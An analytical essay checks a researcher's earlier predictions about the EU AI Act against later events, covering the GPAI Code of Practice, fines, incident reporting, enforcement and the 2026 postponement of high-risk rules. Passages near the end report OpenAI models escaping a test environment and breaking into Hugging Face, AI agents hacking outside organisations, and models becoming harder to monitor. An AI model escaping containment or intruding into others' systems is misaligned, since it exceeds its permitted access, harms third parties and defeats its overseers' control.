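The Act requires providers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but Hoffmann pointed out that it is unclear what this means in practice. Technical standards take years to write, so the Act provides for codes of practice in the meantime. In 2024, she expected the code to involve working groups, broad consultation and performance indicators. She was right about the working groups and the consultation. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 participants. Performance indicators appeared in one draft but not in the final version.

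The Code of July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Hoffmann's CSET (2025) article concentrates on the longest chapter, safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers follow its process before releasing such a model in the EU or significantly updating it.

Providers start by identifying risks, and four are mandatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They have to consider the model's abilities, its tendencies (such as making things up) and the conditions of its use (such as how closely people supervise it). For each risk, they write scenarios of how it could lead to harm, such as a small criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks.

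The provider then gathers evidence about the scenario. It can consult research and incident databases, set the model standard hacking tasks, or hire experts to provoke dangerous behaviour (red teaming). It could also run a human uplift study, which compares how far amateurs get with and without the model. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely the attack is and how bad it would be.

Next, the provider compares the estimate with limits it set in advance, which must be measurable and refer to capabilities. For example, a limit might be that the model cannot break into a well-defended network without expert help. If the model exceeds the limit, the provider has to add safeguards, such as blocking certain requests or restricting access to vetted customers, and assess the risk again. The provider should release the model only when every systemic risk is acceptable.

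Hoffmann considers it critical to set the limits in advance because this stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a launch. This is the best idea in the chapter, but "stops" is too strong, since a provider can revise its limits between models, but only in a document that regulators can read.

The safety and security framework sets out the provider's general process and its limits. For each model, the provider explains in a separate model report how it applied the framework and why it judged the remaining risks acceptable. After release, the provider keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

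The chapter also covers the company's organisation. Hoffmann mentions clear responsibilities, adequate resources and a "healthy risk culture", in which staff can challenge decisions and the company does not retaliate against those who raise concerns with the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four responsibilities that companies must assign: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The Commission published this report, with a detailed checklist, fifteen months after the Code, which suggests that the Code needed further explanation. Prović and Soder add that the EU's whistleblower directive, to which the Code refers, probably doesn't protect employees in the United States, where most of the largest developers are.

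### How demanding is it?

Hoffmann concluded that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". She cited reviews finding that hardly any company had defined an acceptable level of risk, and that fewer than half of the firms examined reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. Henry Papadatos, who commented on the Code during drafting, similarly concluded in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's existing framework fully covered all four mandatory risks. Anthropic's, for instance, omitted manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control.

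However, the drafters seem to have invented few of the Code's individual measures. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft of the safety chapter with published documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. A passage in a policy document doesn't prove that a company does what it describes, and the final Code differed from the draft. The Code was stricter than industry practice in 2025 mainly because it required each company to adopt all the measures and set its limits beforehand.

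One of Hoffmann's two reservations was that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so a careless company can set generous limits and still follow every step. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He concedes that nobody can yet set such a figure for every AI risk. Aviation regulators have decades of accident data, but no comparable data exist for a model that helps someone build a weapon.

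Her other complaint is that the public will see very little. Providers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if a model may be riskier than those already on the EU market, and then only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. In AI Frontiers, Papadatos listed public summaries among the Code's main advances without mentioning these conditions. Hoffmann's reading is more careful, and it matters because the two weaknesses reinforce each other. If companies had to publish their limits, customers and researchers could at least criticise the generous ones, but for now that job falls almost entirely to the regulator.

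Papadatos also identified a gap that Hoffmann doesn't discuss. The Act regulates models on the EU market, so the Code doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, even though the company could lose control of it.

Others objected to the Code for opposite reasons. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups accused the drafters of giving US technology companies privileged access, while Meta's Joel Kaplan said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle advanced AI in Europe. Google's Kent Walker warned that the Code could slow development there, but Google signed it. Chatham House expected the Code to be valuable well beyond Europe.

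Hoffmann thought so too, if enough companies adopted it. Training a model of this size is so expensive that developers are unlikely to make a separate one for Europe, so an evaluation done for EU regulators would also cover the model sold in Texas. But a company can delay a model's release in Europe or not release it there at all, and Prović and Soder mention that providers had threatened delays.

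### Who signed, and what signing is worth

When Hoffmann's article appeared, Meta had refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for it. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Elon Musk's xAI agreed only to the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

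By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. An earlier version listed 28. Eight little-known companies had disappeared and one had joined, but the large American signatories and Mistral AI remained. Meta and big Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. The Code therefore covers most of the leading Western developers but few of the companies best known for releasing powerful models with open weights. Signatories also didn't necessarily meet every commitment already. The Commission accepted in its *General FAQ* (2025) that they might need time, for example to improve their cybersecurity.

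Hoffmann said companies had a strong reason to sign the Code because it offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows it complies with the Act. This misstates the law. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published, but only compliance with such a standard brings the presumption. Article 55 has the same rule for models with systemic risk.

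The European Parliament's research service confirmed in October 2026 that only harmonised standards can provide a legal presumption of conformity, and that the Commission had not requested one for GPAI models. Technology's Legal Edge also told companies that following the Code brings no such presumption. Hoffmann and Papadatos made the same mistake in the same month.

The Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies, but the Commission can still decide that the company's measures fall short, without first having to rebut a presumption of compliance. Hoffmann therefore gave the wrong legal reason for signing, though she was right that companies had good reason to sign. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could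 expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

She also expected the Code to need approval from the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, followed by a formal Commission act. The Commission and the Board confirmed in August 2025 that the Code was adequate, and companies could then rely on it. The formal act was optional, because under the original wording of Article 56, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the Commission "may" approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.

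Hoffmann's last point about the Code has held up better. She wrote that it would signal how much depth and rigour regulators expect even from companies that comply in another way. The AI Office sent providers its first requests for information in August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way.

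## Who enforces the Act, and were her doubts borne out?

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Hoffmann described this structure in her 2024 article for CSET. The AI Office had opened on 16 June 2024, and she counted more than 100 tasks for it, from issuing detailed rules to checking years later whether the Act's lists and thresholds still made sense.

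Three other EU bodies mostly give advice. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the 27 member states, tries to get them all to apply the law consistently. The advisory forum brings in companies, academics and civil society. Independent experts on the scientific panel help the AI Office spot systemic risks and classify models. The advisory forum was slow to start, and elected its chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

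Each member state had to name a market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. The term comes from product safety law, where such an authority checks goods on sale and can make a company withdraw them. Under the AI Act, it also receives incident reports and complaints from the public. Hoffmann reported that data protection authorities wanted this role, and that the Act has them oversee AI in policing, border control, courts and elections whether or not they get it. Her second claim is slightly too strong, because Article 74 lets a state choose another equally independent authority for those areas.

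The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office more to do. According to the preamble of the official text, the office alone now supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group also makes the general-purpose model underneath, with some exceptions. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If Google built a hiring tool on its own Gemini model, the AI Office would normally be in charge, but if a Dublin start-up built the same tool on Gemini, the Irish authorities would supervise it.

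### Little work for outside auditors

Notified bodies are independent organisations accredited by a member state to carry out conformity assessments. Hoffmann called them "accredited algorithmic auditors" and thought the Act's reliance on them looked like an attempt to stimulate a European AI audit industry. She doubted this would have much effect, since only a few types of high-risk system need an outside assessment.

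The amendment's preamble supports her. It notes that biometrics is currently the only area on the Annex III list of sensitive uses where an outside body may be involved. Biometrics accounts for 3 of the list's 25 uses. Most of the remaining work concerns regulated products such as medical devices, where the amendment favours the firms that already certify those products. Under certain conditions, these firms can assess the products' AI for 18 months, and they can use a single application to qualify under both the product law and the AI Act. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment before sale. A new firm that specialises in auditing algorithms will find few customers that the Act requires to hire it.

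### How large the fines can be

In her 2023 CSET primer, Hoffmann wrote that a company that miscategorised its system or broke the rules would face a fine of "at least" €20 million or 4 percent of global turnover. She warned that the numbers could change, but "at least" was wrong because Article 99 of the final law sets maximum fines, as the Commission's 2021 proposal had done. A small company that relied on the primer might have thought that one paperwork error would cost it €20 million.

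In 2024 she wrote "up to" for the highest fines but still said that penalties "range from" €7.5 million, which is also a maximum. She also left out the middle band of fines, which covers most of the duties for high-risk systems.

| Breach | Maximum fine for a large company, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned AI practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
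| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

For a banned practice, the calculation is:

maximum fine = the larger of €35 million and 7% × worldwide annual turnover

A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay at most €140 million, which is 7 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 7 percent is only €21 million, so the maximum is €35 million. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000.

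The actual fine depends on factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately. National authorities can also issue warnings. Only the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules on those models.

### Incidents and near misses

Hoffmann studies AI incidents, and she gave incident reporting its own section in the primer. She argued that even the best testing will not prevent all harm, so developers and regulators have to track what goes wrong and learn from it. She expected the reports to become "a vital source of information" for AI safety. The Commission planned to use them to assess whether the Act works, for instance by counting incidents as a share of the systems in use.

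The draft definition Hoffmann described covered any incident or malfunction that "led to, might have led or might lead to" serious harm. The final Article 3(49) covers only those that directly or indirectly lead to such harm. The harm can be a death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

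Suppose a hospital's triage software ranks a patient with a heart attack as a minor case, and a nurse notices in time. The draft definition would have required the provider to report this. The final one does not, even though a nurse at another hospital might miss the same error. The narrower definition is easier for companies to apply and spares authorities many reports about things that "might" have happened. But it also excludes many of the cases from which developers could learn before anyone is hurt, which is why Hoffmann wanted the reports.

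She also noted that the drafts left the deadlines open. Article 73 now gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025 and published a draft that September. Under the draft's broad interpretation of "indirectly", a provider has to report an incident if its software misreads a scan and a doctor relying on the result then harms the patient. Since this duty covers only high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

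Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU, but in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubted that the Act required a report, since the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

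### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, access their models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The providers' duties had applied for a year by then, during which the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Hoffmann's 2024 timetable lists August 2025 as the start of both penalties and the general-purpose rules, but doesn't mention that fines for these providers would start a year later.

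The Commission also had to write the procedural rules, which have been in force since 10 August and are reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how providers must grant access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how a company can defend itself before it is fined. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain to the Commission if the model's provider breaks the rules. Mätzler adds that the AI Office launched a tool for whistleblowers.

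The EU sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In September, a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also quotes him as saying that the Act "is fully enforced". That could only have been true of the parts that already applied, since the high-risk rules were more than a year away.

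By October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that meant to test its model in a sealed environment can argue that it never tested in real-world conditions, though the company whose servers the model broke into may disagree. Even if the test is exempt, the AI Office can still ask the provider what it learned from the test about the models it already sells in Europe.

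The Commission seems to be taking that route. Uuk reports that in November it asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, urged the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

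Hoffmann's worry about the AI Office's resources was justified. In 2024, she put them at 140 people and "only" €46.5 million, and predicted that attracting talent would be a "tremendous challenge". Two years later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each provider that received a request in August. This figure covers only one unit, so it doesn't mean that the office has shrunk. But the New York Times reported that staff and budget limits had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The 2026 amendment calls on the Commission to give the office adequate money and permanent technical experts, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

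She also wrote that "a visible regulatory impact before 2026 is unlikely". She was right about enforcement, but less so about the Code of Practice, which most leading Western developers had signed by August 2025.

### Late authorities and late standards

Hoffmann expected national bodies to have even less money than the AI Office. Several of them were not ready on time. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) reports that Germany's law on who enforces the Act took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline, and gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecoms and energy networks. That role therefore did not go to the data protection authorities. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that people in Denmark still had no national authority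 to complain to when the transparency rules began to apply that August.

The technical standards were even later. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's research service. Hoffmann wrote in 2024 that she did not expect harmonised standards before 2027. One appeared in October 2026, slightly earlier than she predicted, while the rest were still in development.

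That standard covers the quality management system, so it doesn't set how accurate an AI system that ranks job applicants has to be. Her 2023 question of what counts as "accurate enough" remains open.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU responded to these delays by postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, eight months after Hoffmann and Daniels's op-ed on the EU's change of strategy.

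Sources disagree about when the amendment was adopted. Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the official text records a vote in Parliament on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. Parliament's record of its vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), confirms the June date. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Without the amendment, the rules for listed high-risk uses would have started to apply six days later, on 2 August.

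| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, otherwise unchanged |
| Ninth ban | None | 2 December 2026 |
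| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble gives two main reasons for the postponement: standards and guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the preamble, keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs without justification. This is a fair point for a company that would have had to design its tests without a standard and perhaps redesign them once one appeared. But as Hoffmann explained in 2023, companies don't have to use the standards if they can show that another technical solution is just as good. Compliance without standards would therefore have been harder and less certain, but not impossible. The member states' slowness is a weaker reason, because the governments that missed their own deadline were among those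 that voted for the delay.

The delay hurts the people whom the high-risk rules protect. A job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 can still use data protection and anti-discrimination law, but the AI Act will not yet have required the software's provider to test it for bias. The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules permanently, because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Hoffmann wrote that high-risk systems already on the market have until 2030 to comply, but that deadline applies only to systems intended for public authorities. Private companies can keep an unchanged older system for longer.

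Others think the amendment did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels only gave itself more time. She is largely right about companies that sell hiring software, because nearly all the duties they would have faced in 2026 will still apply to them from December 2027. Machinery makers gained more, since their products moved out of the Act's direct high-risk rules, and small and medium-sized companies can now use a simpler quality management system. The amendment was not purely deregulatory, since it also added a ban and gave the AI Office more power.

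The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council made those dates the fixed start dates. Companies can now plan for them, but if the remaining standards are late again, providers will face the same problem in December 2027 that the postponement was supposed to solve.
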